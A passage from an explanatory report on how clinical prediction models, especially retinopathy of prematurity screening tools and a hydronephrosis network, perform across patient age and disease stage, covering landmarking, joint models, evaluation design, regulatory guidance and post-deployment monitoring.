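2. For each week from 6 to 14 after birth, a separate logistic regression updates that estimate. It uses whether doctors have seen any ROP, the baby's age when they first saw it, and the interaction between the two.

At each step, infants who score below a threshold can stop having examinations. The researchers set these thresholds separately by gestational age so that no treated infant in the development data fell below them. The 100% sensitivity in the first column of the table is therefore a result of how they chose the thresholds. The specificities are cumulative, counting every untreated infant whom the tool would have released from examinations by that week.

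| | Development (6,991 infants) | Validation (1,241 infants) |
|---|---|---|
| Treated infants | 287 | 49 |
| Treated infants missed | 0 | 1 |
| Specificity at birth | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Specificity by week 8 | 60.5% | 53.5% |
| Specificity by week 12 | 75.5% | 69.6% |

The validation infants came from Sweden, Germany and two American hospitals. The one missed infant, born at 30 weeks with severe malformations, fell below the thresholds at birth and at weeks 6 and 7. Pivodic and colleagues point out that doctors would have screened this baby anyway for medical reasons. If this infant is counted as a miss, sensitivity at birth was 98% (48 of 49).

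Most of the benefit went to the more mature babies. In the development data, specificity at birth was 76.8% among babies born at 28 weeks' gestation or later and only 11.9% among those born earlier. By week 12, it had risen to 95.5% and 40.6%, respectively. At birth, the tool released no babies born at 24 or 25 weeks. Repeated updating mattered more for the less mature babies: about 70% of their releases by week 12 came after birth, compared with about 20% for the more mature babies.

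By week 12, the eye examinations had allowed the tool to release another fifth of the untreated infants, but the AUROC barely reflected this benefit, staying between 0.91 and 0.93 across all the models.

The perfect sensitivity in development is less reliable than it appears. A threshold that must catch every case depends on the treated infant with the lowest score, so one unusual baby can move it a long way. The researchers excluded three infants who did not meet the criteria but were treated anyway. That is reasonable, but similar babies will turn up in practice. In cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on infants left out of its training, specificity at birth dropped from 53.1% to 48.0%.

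### Comparisons with other tools

Pivodic and colleagues also compared DIGIROP-Screen with four older tools on the American infants. The older tools rely on weight gain after birth because slow growth is a warning sign of ROP. Their sensitivity ranged from 88.5% to 100%. One of them, CHOP-ROP from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, had a specificity of 27.5% when its threshold was set for 100% sensitivity, compared with 48.7% for DIGIROP-Screen at eight weeks.

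A tool can also reach high sensitivity with a less cautious threshold if there is a later check. For CHOP-ROP, researchers proposed examining low-risk babies once, at 37 weeks of postmenstrual age, and continuing examinations only if they found ROP. That timing seems sensible because treatment in the Swedish data took place at about 38 weeks on average, but it is risky because some babies need treatment well before 37 weeks.

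*Development of Modified Screening Criteria for Retinopathy of Prematurity* (Binenbaum, Bell and colleagues, 2018) replaced the formula with six simple criteria, known as G-ROP. A baby needs examinations if any one applies. Two concern gestational age and birth weight, and one is hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. The other three apply when weight gain falls below a threshold that depends on the baby's age: 120 g from day 10 to day 19, 180 g from day 20 to day 29, and 170 g from day 30 to day 39. Among 7,483 infants, the criteria caught every case of type 1 ROP, the severe form that needs treatment, and would have spared 30.3% of infants any examination.

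Pivodic and colleagues (2026) compared the G-ROP criteria with a new version of DIGIROP in 245 infants from western Sweden. G-ROP and DIGIROP both identified all 24 treated infants, while WINROP, an older tool based on weight gain, missed 9. At ten weeks, DIGIROP had a specificity of 49.3%, compared with 25.3% and 30.8% for two versions of G-ROP.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of weekly models, because DIGIROP also uses eye examination findings, while the older tools mostly use birth data and weight. A fair test would compare the weekly regressions with a single regression that had the same inputs plus the baby's age.

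Wu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model*, instead trained a network at only one point in screening. They used photographs from the first screening of 725 Chinese infants, none of whom yet had visible ROP, and 46 facts from each baby's medical record to predict who would later develop the disease. They set the threshold to catch every case, then applied it to 90 infants at another hospital. The AUROC there was 0.94, slightly better than the 0.90 in the original data, and sensitivity was still 100%. But specificity fell from 37.8% to 7.5%, so using the network would have released only about five of the 65 infants who did not develop ROP.

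The infants at the second hospital were born almost three weeks earlier on average, which probably raised all their scores. A threshold that depended on gestational age might have prevented much of this loss. The high AUROC also supports the view that a single examination contains most of the information, though the medical records may have supplied much of it.

### Updating predictions among those still at risk

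Landmarking answers a question that changes with time: given everything known about a patient now, what is the risk in the next few months? The developers choose a series of times, called landmarks, and do the following at each one:

1. Keep only the patients who are still under follow-up and have not yet had the event.
2. Take each patient's most recent measurements from before the landmark.
3. Record who has the event within a fixed window afterwards, and ignore anything later.
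4. Fit a survival model to these data.

For a patient with measurements x(s) at landmark s, the usual model for the hazard, the instantaneous risk of the event at a later time t, is:

h(t | s, x(s)) = h₀(t | s) × exp(β(s) × x(s)), for t between s and s + w

Here w is the length of the window, h₀ is the hazard when x(s) is zero, and β(s) is the effect of the measurements, which can differ between landmarks. The chance of the event within the window is:

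risk = 1 − exp(−H₀(s) × exp(β(s) × x(s)))

where H₀(s) is the total of h₀ over the window.

Suppose x is 1 if a baby has visible ROP and 0 otherwise, and the window is four weeks. The numbers below are invented.

| Landmark | H₀(s) | β(s) | Risk without visible ROP | Risk with visible ROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 0.010 | 2.3 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 14 weeks | 0.004 | 1.6 | 0.4% | 2.0% |

The same finding implies almost five times the risk at 10 weeks as at 14 weeks, partly because the baseline risk is lower at 14 weeks and partly because the finding has a weaker effect then.

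Developers can fit a separate model at each landmark or let the effect vary smoothly with time, for example as β(s) = β₀ + β₁s. The smooth version estimates these two coefficients from all the landmarks, so it needs fewer cases. It also avoids sudden jumps in risk.

Landmarking deals directly with the changing mix of patients at later visits by removing those who have already had surgery or left follow-up. It still assumes that patients who leave have the same future risk as similar patients who stay. In hydronephrosis, children leave because they have recovered, so this assumption holds only if the measurements capture the recovery.

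DIGIROP-Screen resembles landmarking in that it makes a new prediction each week from what doctors know by then, and the 2026 test left out infants who had already received treatment. But it predicts treatment at any later time instead of within a window. The published percentages also imply that all 1,445 untreated infants stayed in the calculation every week, including those whose retinas had already matured. Infants with mature retinas are easy to classify, so including them probably makes specificity at later weeks look higher than it would be among infants whom doctors were still examining.

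Foote, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Risk Prediction for Treated Retinopathy of Prematurity in Infants*, used a similar schedule on a much larger scale. They trained models at two-week intervals from day 14 to day 98 on 103,701 American infants, 3,301 of whom were treated. In 25,105 later infants, the day-28 model had an AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.903 for a logistic regression. With a threshold for 100% sensitivity, the day-28 model could have reduced the number of infants needing screening by 14%.

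### When the latest examination is out of date

A landmark model uses the latest measurement even if it is old. For the boy with hydronephrosis, the model would still be using the scan taken at 11 months when he reached the 15-month landmark. That scan showed only grade 2 swelling, but his kidney was probably getting worse by 15 months.

A missing record caused DIGIROP-Screen's only miss in the 2026 Swedish test. By week 9, one infant had gone three weeks without an examination, and the database had no record of when ROP first appeared. The model treated the missing record as meaning no ROP and rated the infant safe to release. Pivodic and colleagues excluded this infant when they reported 100% sensitivity at every week. With the infant included, sensitivity at week 9 was 80 of 81, or 98.8%.

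The earlier model had flagged the same baby, and the weekly model did so at week 10, but the week 10 flag would not have helped if doctors had stopped the examinations at week 9. Cumulative specificity counts every release a tool has made so far, so the matching measure of sensitivity should count every treated infant the tool has ever released as a miss. On that basis, the updated tool's sensitivity in this cohort was at most 84 of 85. A simple safeguard would be to make no prediction when the last examination is more than a set number of days old.

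Fixed schedules can also begin too late. Ophthalmology 360's *Early ROP screening urged for extremely premature infants, study finds* reports that babies born before 24 weeks are at higher risk of severe ROP early in life and may need examinations well before 31 weeks of postmenstrual age. A baby born at 22 weeks is nine weeks old at 31 weeks of postmenstrual age, but the earliest treatment in the Swedish cohort was 5.7 weeks after birth. The first version of DIGIROP-Screen had no training data from babies born before 24 weeks.

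### Modelling the measurements and the outcome together

A joint model estimates a patient's underlying course from all the measurements and links that course to the risk of the event. *Bayesian Joint Modelling of Longitudinal Creatinine Trajectories in Children with Auto-Immune Disorders* (Selimi, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026) applied one to 8,702 creatinine measurements from 514 children at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Fifty-seven of the children died or were diagnosed with acute or chronic kidney disease.

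One half of the model describes the measurements. For child i at time s:

yᵢ(s) = ηᵢ(s) + error

ηᵢ(s) = average course for children with these characteristics + child i's own deviation

Here y is the logarithm of the measured creatinine and η is the child's true level. The model can then treat a single high reading as partly error, especially if the readings around it are normal. A joint model accounts for maturation by letting the average course depend on age.

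The other half describes the hazard of the event:

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(effects of the child's characteristics + α₁ηᵢ(t) + α₂ηᵢ′(t))

The term ηᵢ′(t) is the slope of the child's curve at time t. Suppose two children have the same creatinine today, but one's level is stable and the other's log creatinine is rising by 0.5 a year. If α₂ were 1, the second child's risk would be exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65 times the first child's. Selimi and colleagues also describe versions in which the risk depends on the current level alone or on total exposure so far. Unlike the temporal shift and LSTM networks for hydronephrosis, a joint model uses the dates of the examinations.

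The two-stage approach fits the curves first and then puts the fitted values into an ordinary survival model. Selimi and colleagues note that it underestimates the link between the measurements and the event. One reason is that the survival model treats the fitted values as exact. Another is that sick patients leave the data when they have the event, so the curves come disproportionately from healthier patients.

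Joint models depend on stronger assumptions than landmarking. The curves must have roughly the right shape, and the measurements and the event must be independent after accounting for each child's own deviation. The frequency of testing can also cause problems, because a standard joint model uses the test values but does not account for why the tests were ordered. The London children had between 2 and 313 measurements each, and some had many close to the time of the event, presumably because doctors were already worried.

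Selimi and colleagues found a strong association between creatinine and kidney disease, but this is partly circular, because doctors use a rise in creatinine to diagnose acute kidney injury. They also measured time from 1 April 2019, the start of the study, which is an unusual choice for patients who are growing. The baseline hazard λ₀(t) therefore describes how risk varied between calendar dates, and the child's age enters the model separately, as age at the start of follow-up. In a disease like ROP, whose risk peaks at a certain age, a baseline hazard based on calendar time would miss the peak.

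To use a joint model with images, a developer needs a number to track over time, such as the width of the renal pelvis. A network's score could be used instead, but any error in the score that grew with the child's age would look like a change in the disease.

### What splitting the data costs

An age-specific model fits its own band better, but it learns from fewer patients. The balance is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a disease is rare and a model estimates the effect of one measurement, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. If the effect is modest, the variance of the estimate is about 1 divided by the number of cases. With n cases in an age band, N cases overall, a true effect β in the band and an average effect β̄ across all ages, the expected squared errors are:

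separate model: 1/n

pooled model: (β − β̄)² + 1/N

The separate model is better only if the effect in the band differs from the average by more than √(1/n − 1/N). With 300 cases in total, this gives:

| Cases in the age band | Difference in effect needed | As a ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 1.09 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 1.36 |

A separate model for an age band with 100 cases helps even when age changes a measurement's effect by only a tenth. If the band has ten cases, age must change the effect by more than a third for a separate model to help. Fitting the model to one band's cases adds error to the estimated effect of each measurement, so the error accumulates in a model with many measurements.

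Foote and colleagues had 3,301 treated infants, enough to fit a separate model every two weeks. DIGIROP-Screen had only 287, but each of its weekly regressions takes the risk estimate from birth, which comes from infants of all gestational ages, as a single input, so only a few effects have to be estimated again each week. The weekly models also share most of their cases, because an infant treated at 13 weeks counts as a case in every earlier week's model.

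There are still fewer cases at later weeks, which makes estimates of sensitivity less certain. In the 2026 test, 84 treated infants remained at week 6 and 32 at week 14. DIGIROP identified all of them at both times, but the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity fell from 95.7% to 89.1%.

Developers don't have to choose between full separation and full pooling. A compromise, partial pooling, takes a weighted average of the band's own estimate and the pooled one. If the true effects vary between bands with a standard deviation of τ, the best weight for the band's own estimate is roughly:

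weight = τ² / (τ² + 1/n)

With τ at 0.2, an age band's own data get 55% of the weight in its estimate if the band has 30 cases, and 29% if it has ten. The fewer cases a band has, the more its estimate relies on patients of other ages.

Neural networks can share what they learn in a similar way. In *Reliable prediction of childhood obesity using only routinely collected EHRs is possible*, Gupta, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the health records of 36,191 American children. One part condenses the first two years of life into a list of numbers, and the network then adds the records of each later year up to the child's current age. It predicts obesity within the next three years for children aged two to seven. Its AUROC is above 0.8 at every age and peaks at around 0.9.

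Using records up to age two, the network predicted obesity at five with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.71 from the child's latest weight category alone. This is a larger improvement than the Toronto group found from combining scans, but the network also used diagnoses, medicines and family history, so repeated measurements explain only part of the gain. Early records have limits, since 49% of the children with obesity at ten had been a normal weight in infancy.

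### When pooling is the better choice

Pooled training is better when there are few cases at later ages and the signs of disease change little with age. Both seem to be true of hydronephrosis. The first Toronto training set had nine observations of surgical kidneys in children aged two to five and none in older children. By the formula above, even in a model with one measurement, the measurement's effect would have to differ between age groups by a factour of almost 1.4 to justify a separate model for those nine. A separate network, which would also have to learn what a swollen kidney looks like, has no realistic chance of doing better than a pooled one.

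Pooling also works well when much of the task is the same at every stage. Networks trained jointly on tumours before and after surgery matched the networks specialised for each stage on that stage's patients. Networks transferred between newborns and older babies did better than networks trained from scratch on a few infants. Separate models make more sense when an image feature reverses, as T1 contrast does in the infant brain, or when risk changes as fast as it does in ROP and a registry has hundreds of cases to train on.

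For hydronephrosis, the most practical design may be to train one network on scans from all visits, then fit a landmark model with only the network's score and the child's age as inputs. The landmark model would have few parameters to estimate, and it could predict surgery within the next six months, which is closer to the surgeon's decision than whether the child will ever have an operation. Predictions for later visits would need data from several hospitals, because only eight of the kidneys seen at a fifth ultrasound in that training set went to surgery.

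## How evaluators should test a model across age and disease stage

Evaluators can test whether growth and advancing disease make a model miss cases by training the same network separately on early and late records and comparing what each version misses. They should choose the patients, the outcome and the threshold before seeing any results, because each choice can create or hide a loss of sensitivity.

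### Ages, stages and the outcome

Evaluators should start by writing down which patients the model is for. For the Toronto network, that might be children under five with a swollen kidney who have not had a pyeloplasty. This excludes the last two scans of the boy in the invented record, since doctors are asking a different question after surgery. "Early" scans could then be those before the first birthday, and "late" scans those between the second and fifth birthdays. Leaving out the year in between makes the two groups clearly different.

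Evaluators should group children by disease stage as well as age, for example into grades 1–2 and grades 3–4, because children in either age group can have mild or severe swelling. This gives four combinations of age and stage, and evaluators should report results for each.

The outcome needs a time limit, which the Toronto label lacks. "Surgery within twelve months of the scan" means the same at every age.

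Within each cell, sick and healthy patients should come from the same hospitals. Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Machine Learning Models*, showed the risk of using different sources. They trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, with all the pneumonia images from children and all the healthy ones from adults. It reached an F1 score of 98.7%, but classified only 3.86% of 1,349 X-rays of healthy children correctly. The network had evidently learned to tell children from adults, or one image collection from the other.

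### Keeping each patient's visits together

Evaluators should put all of a child's scans, of both kidneys, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the network can match a test scan to a training scan of the same kidney and reproduce its label.

Maleki and colleagues measured this effect with 110 microscope slides of lung tumours, which they cut into 200 patches each. Randomly splitting a patient's patches between the training and test sets raised the F1 score by 21.8% compared with keeping them in the same set. They trained only one network with each method, so the exact figure is uncertain.

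In a comparison of early and late visits, this leak would make training on early scans look sufficient even if it wasn't. If evaluators trained on every child's early scans and tested on every child's late scans, many children would be in both sets, and the network could do well on the late scans because it had trained on the same kidneys.

In *Monitoring morphometric drift in lifelong learning segmentation of the spinal cord*, Karthik, Bédard and colleagues (2025) used a dataset of 1,631 people from 75 sites. They assigned 80% of the people at each site to training and 20% to testing, and kept each person's scans and sessions together so that no one appeared in both sets.

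Splitting by hospital is stricter still. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data. But equipment also differs between hospitals, so evaluators should first run the comparison on new patients from the original hospitals, where it better isolates the effect of age, and then repeat it at other hospitals.

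### Three training sets of equal size

Evaluators should train one network on early records only, another on late records only, and a third on an equal mixture of the two. The three training sets should have the same number of scans and the same number of positives. In Sherman and colleagues' study of hospital deaths, unequal numbers of examples made the effect of timing hard to isolate. Evaluators should also train each network several times from different random starting points, because two runs on the same data can give different results.

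The scarcest group limits the size of all three sets. If only 60 late positives are available for training, the early set can include only 60 positives too, and all three networks will be weaker than they could be. A fourth network, trained on every available record, would show the performance a hospital could expect in practice.

Each network then makes predictions for both early and late records. Fernández-Narro and colleagues used a similar grid for calendar time, testing each of their yearly models on all twelve years. They set the threshold on validation data from the most recent year. Doing the same in a test of patient-time shift would mean setting every threshold on late records. That would give the early-trained network information about late patients that its developers would not have had, and it could hide the drop in performance that the test is meant to detect.

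Evaluators should set each network's threshold using validation patients with the same mix of ages as that network's training data. They might choose the threshold that gives 90% sensitivity among those patients, then keep it fixed.

This threshold also has a margin of error. With 50 positives in the validation data, a threshold chosen for 90% sensitivity could have a true sensitivity of roughly 82% to 98%. With 200 positives, the range narrows to about 86% to 94%. A threshold set too high or too low shifts the same network's early and late results in the same direction, so the difference between them is usually more reliable than either result alone.

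### Intervals that allow for repeated visits

Evaluators should report sensitivity, specificity and a measure of calibration for each cell. The AUROC helps explain a loss in performance, but a drop in sensitivity can go undetected if it is the only measure.

The usual confidence intervals assume that every scan is independent, and three scans of the same kidney are not. If each patient has m scans and the correlation between errors on the same patient is ρ, the effective number of scans is:

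effective number = actual number / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 150 positive scans, three from each patient, and a within-patient correlation of 0.6, the effective sample size is 150 / 2.2, or about 68. The 95% margin of error around a sensitivity of 90% is then 7.1 percentage points, compared with 4.8 if all 150 scans were independent.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by picking one scan at random from each child in each cell. To use all the scans, they can use a bootstrap that samples children instead of scans:

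1. Draw children at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Include all the scans of each child drawn, twice if the child comes up twice.
3. Calculate the results in every cell and the differences between cells.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the values.

Ideally, the same children would supply both the early and the late scans, so that differences between children could not explain the result. This is possible for specificity, because a child who never needs surgery can supply both scans, but not for sensitivity. A child who has surgery within twelve months of an early scan has no late scan from before the operation, so the early and late positives must be different children. Evaluators should therefore compare the two groups' other characteristics, such as sex and the grade of swelling at the first visit.

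### How to read the results

The results below are invented and are for late records. In both age groups, 15% of patients have the outcome. On early records, the early-trained network has a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 76%, an AUROC of 0.92 and an average predicted risk of 15%. Scores follow normal distributions. The pooled network can distinguish early scans from late ones using the image.

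| What differs at late visits | Training records | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores are lower | Early | 61% | 96% | 0.92 | 5% |
| | Late | 90% | 76% | 0.92 | 15% |
| | Pooled | 90% | 76% | 0.92 | 15% |
| The signs of disease | Early | 72% | 66% | 0.76 | 15% |
| | Late | 90% | 76% | 0.92 | 15% |
| | Pooled | 90% | 76% | 0.92 | 15% |
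| Cases are harder | Early | 72% | 76% | 0.82 | 12% |
| | Late | 90% | 51% | 0.82 | 15% |
| | Pooled | 89% | 54% | 0.82 | 15% |

When all its scores are lower at late visits, the network trained on early visits still ranks patients as well as before, but it predicts a third of the true risk. Its threshold is then too high, and lowering it would restore the original sensitivity and specificity without retraining.

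When the signs have changed, the early-trained network ranks patients much worse than the late-trained one. The late images contain enough information, but the early-trained network learned the wrong rule for reading them and needs late training data. The problem shows up in the calibration slope, which falls from 1 to 0.5, but not in the average predicted risk, because risks that are too low for sick patients cancel out risks that are too high for healthy ones.

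When the cases are harder, training on late patients doesn't improve the AUROC. The late-trained network reaches 90% sensitivity only because its threshold came from late patients, and it raises false alarms for about half of the healthy patients. Training on more late scans would not help much. Doctors would need another kind of test or have to wait until the disease is easier to see.

The early-trained network has 72% sensitivity in both of the last two patterns. Evaluators who tested only that network could see the missed cases but would have trouble telling whether more training data would help.

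Real results will usually combine several patterns. The AUROC can give a rough division of the loss, where A(early, late) is the AUROC of the early-trained network on late records:

loss from harder records = A(early, early) − A(late, late)

loss from training = A(late, late) − A(early, late)

If the three values are 0.92, 0.86 and 0.80, half of the 0.12 loss comes from harder records and half from training. A uniform shift in scores would not appear in either half, so evaluators still have to check the threshold.

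If training on early visits caused a large loss of performance at late visits, that would support the view that later examinations are a different kind of data. If the early-trained network missed no more cases at late visits, and the confidence interval excluded any important loss, the same rule for reading a scan would appear to hold at every visit. Evaluators can check whether equipment explains a loss by repeating the comparison on scans from one make of scanner and one period, since a loss that appears only when the scanner changes is not due to growth.

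### How many positives each cell needs

Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the condition, so a large test set can still give a very uncertain answer. To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the number of independent positives needed is about:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a sensitivity of 90% with a margin of error of five percentage points requires 139 kidneys that went to surgery. If one kidney in 15 goes to surgery, as at the fifth ultrasound in the first Toronto training set, evaluators would need about 2,085 kidneys at that visit, and more if they counted only surgery within twelve months.

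Comparing sensitivity between two cells takes more patients than estimating it in one, because both estimates are uncertain. With 139 positives in each cell, the margin of error for the difference is about seven points. Reducing it to five points takes 277 positives per cell. Evaluators need about 565 per cell for an 80% chance of showing that late sensitivity is no more than five points lower, assuming the true sensitivities are equal.

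Comparing two networks on the same late patients is easier than comparing performance across ages. If an early-trained and a late-trained network have similar sensitivity and disagree on one in ten positive cases, 139 positives give a margin of error of about 5.3 percentage points for the difference in sensitivity. This comparison shows whether late training helps, and it may be feasible even when a comparison across ages is not.

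With only five positives, estimated sensitivity changes in steps of 20 percentage points. If a network detects all five, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 48% to 100%. A network with a true sensitivity of 60% would detect all five about 8% of the time.

### When late cases are too few

Hospitals can combine their data, provided that each contributes both sick and healthy children at the later ages. Evaluators can also estimate sensitivity as a smooth curve across ages, which uses every positive case but assumes that sensitivity doesn't change abruptly. Neither method helps if there are almost no late cases anywhere. The report should then give raw counts, such as "four of five", because "80%" suggests more precision than the data support.

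The remaining option is to limit the model's approved use. Under the FDA's draft guidance, poor performance in a subgroup can make a device unsafe for that group and may affect who the device is for. Too little evidence about a subgroup should have the same effect. Evaluators could decide in advance that an age-and-stage cell passes only if the lower end of its confidence interval for sensitivity is above 80%. A network that found 27 of 30 late cases would fail, because its observed sensitivity would be 90% but the interval would run from about 73% to 98%.

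The first Toronto training set had so few surgical cases over the age of two that a reasonable approval would cover only children under two who have not had a pyeloplasty. The software should check the child's age and surgical history and withhold its score if the child falls outside those limits, since busy clinicians may overlook a restriction on the label.

The restriction need not be permanent. The hospital can run the network on older children with the scores hidden, as in a silent trial, until enough of them have had surgery. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers a related process, in which a manufacturer describes planned changes and the agency authorises them along with the device. Such a plan suits retraining for ages that the device already covers, but adding an age group changes who the device is for, so the manufacturer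 should expect to submit new evidence.

### What the guidelines and regulators ask

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist of what authors should report in prediction studies. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for readers to assess a model's development and the risk of bias in its evaluation. The table compares the main checklists from these two international guidelines with the FDA's draft guidance for manufacturers.

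| Topic | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI | FDA draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Results for key subgroups | Representative dataset | Subgroup analysis by age |
| Disease stage | No separate item | No separate question | Description of severity; subgroup analysis by disease variables |
| Repeated examinations | No separate item | No separate question | Longitudinal data for some prognostic devices |
| Threshold | Explanation of how authors chose it | No separate question | Explanation of how developers chose it |
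| Monitoring after deployment | No item | No question | Monitoring plan, often optional |

Several other TRIPOD+AI items would help readers detect patient-time shift. Authors should report the treatments patients received, when each input was measured, the outcome's time horizon and how the test data differ from the training data. They should also justify the sample size and give confidence intervals. Collins and colleagues define test data as sharing no participants with the training data, which rules out splitting one child's visits between the two.

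But researchers choose which subgroups count as key. A paper could complete the checklist by reporting results by sex and ethnicity, without showing how the model performed at later visits. The checklist does include an item on how researchers handled differences between clusters of data, but its examples of clusters are hospitals and countries, not repeated visits by one patient.

PROBAST+AI addresses timing more directly. Assessors use it to judge whether the inputs would be available when doctors need the prediction, whether the interval between inputs and outcome was appropriate, whether the researchers handled censored patients properly, and whether there was data leakage. They can separately record a concern that a study's patients, or the timing of its measurements, don't match the intended use. They should do so when a model meant for follow-up visits was tested only at first visits,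 but they have to think of this themselves because no question mentions follow-up visits.

The FDA draft is the most specific about age and disease, but it requires adequate statistical power for a subgroup only when the manufacturer makes a specific performance claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, "reasonable numbers of patients" are enough. A manufacturer could therefore claim that a device works in children under five as a group, even if the test data included only a handful of positive cases in children over two.

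The draft is also not yet final. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

In Europe, the AI Act of 2024 requires the data for high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative of the people the system is for, and requires providers to monitor performance throughout the system's lifetime. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also requires manufacturers to monitor devices on the market. These general duties don't specify separate results for each disease stage or visit.

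Regulators' demands matter because few manufacturers publish such evidence voluntarily. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for studies of every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to registered prospective trials. Most of the studies were observational, with small, uniform groups of patients and limited subgroup analyses.

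### Monitoring by age and stage

A model that passes these tests can still fail later, and the failure may take long to detect because few positive cases occur at later ages. Suppose a hospital sees ten positive cases a year among children over two and investigates if the model misses three or more. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 70%, the hospital would have a 62% chance of noticing within a year. It would also have a 7% chance each year of investigating a model whose sensitivity was still 90%.

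A change in the share of patients flagged can reveal a possible problem before outcomes are available. If the share fell from 30% to 15% among children over two but stayed level among infants, staff could start looking for a cause. The drop would be a reason to check the model but wouldn't prove that it had missed cases, because the older children might simply be healthier.

The FDA draft suggests that monitoring plans look for changes in patient demographics, disease prevalence, input data and users' behaviour. It generally doesn't require a plan for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which is for devices similar to ones already on the market. A plan that looks only for changes wouldn't detect that a model has always missed more cases among older children, so hospitals need the results from each cell before deployment as a baseline.

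Evaluators should also test each new version of a model. Karthik and colleagues set up a program that runs every new release of their spinal cord network on scans of the same 49 healthy people and compares its measurements with those of earlier versions. Developers could do the same with a fixed set of early and late scans that includes sick patients. This would show whether a new version performs worse on late visits, but it could not detect changes in the patients themselves, because the test scans stay the same.

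In December 2026, ECRI, an American healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor AI devices in real use (ECRI, 2026). According to a Taiwanese news report (康, 2026), participating hospitals will supply twelve months of data and ECRI will publish results on a public dashboard. These results can help detect patient-time shift only if ECRI breaks them down by age and disease stage.

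Someone must also be able to act on a warning. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, told buyers to work out how they would spot a failure and who has authority to switch a device off. With separate results for each combination of age and disease stage, a hospital could switch the model off for children over two and keep using it for infants.

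### Outcomes that arrive late

If the outcome is surgery within twelve months, evaluators cannot calculate the sensitivity for January's scans until the following January. Twelve months of hospital data would therefore provide complete outcomes only for scans from the very start of the period.

Evaluating a model before follow-up is complete can make it look better than it is. Suppose 15 of the children scanned in January will have surgery within a year. After six months, surgeons have operated on nine, all with severe swelling, and the model flagged all nine, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. The other six have surgery in the second half of the year, and the model flagged only three of them. Its true sensitivity is 12 of 15, or 80%.

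Hospitals should group scans by date and evaluate the model on each group only after that group's whole follow-up window has passed. They can shorten the wait by also tracking an earlier outcome, such as a renogram that shows obstruction. This helps only if doctors order renograms for the same kinds of children whether or not the model flags them.

Clinicians are unlikely to notice delayed failures on their own. The FDA draft notes that when a model predicts a future outcome, the professional who uses the prediction may not be the one who later sees the patient. A paediatrician who discharges a child with a low score at age one may never hear that the child had an operation at age three.

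### When treatment prevents the event

Once doctors act on a model's warnings, they change the outcomes that evaluators use to judge it. If the model predicts surgery, a high score that leads to surgery will look correct. If it predicts harm that treatment can prevent, such as permanent loss of kidney function, a correct warning looks like a false alarm when treatment prevents the harm.

The table below uses invented data for 100 patients at each of two disease stages, all of whom would lose kidney function without treatment. The model flags 90 of the 100 at each stage, so its true sensitivity is 90% at both.

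| | Mild disease | Advanced disease |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and treatment prevents the loss | 80 | 30 |
| Flagged, but the loss still occurs | 10 | 60 |
| Not flagged, and the loss occurs | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 10 of 20 (50%) | 60 of 70 (86%) |

The model seems to miss half of the mild-stage cases only because treatment works better at that stage. Retraining on these outcomes could make it worse, since most of the mild patients it had correctly flagged would be labeled "healthy".

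The number of missed cases among unflagged patients is more reliable, because the model's warnings don't change those patients' treatment. In the table, it is ten at both stages. Hospitals can track missed cases per 1,000 unflagged patients in each cell, although this rate also rises when the disease becomes more common.

To measure a model's sensitivity, a hospital needs some patients whose care doesn't depend on the model's score. It could introduce the model on different wards at different times and use the wards that don't have it yet as a comparison, or it could ask experts who cannot see the scores to judge a random sample of scans. Expert judgement is faster, but experts may miss the same faint signs as the model, especially at the stages where disease is hardest to see.
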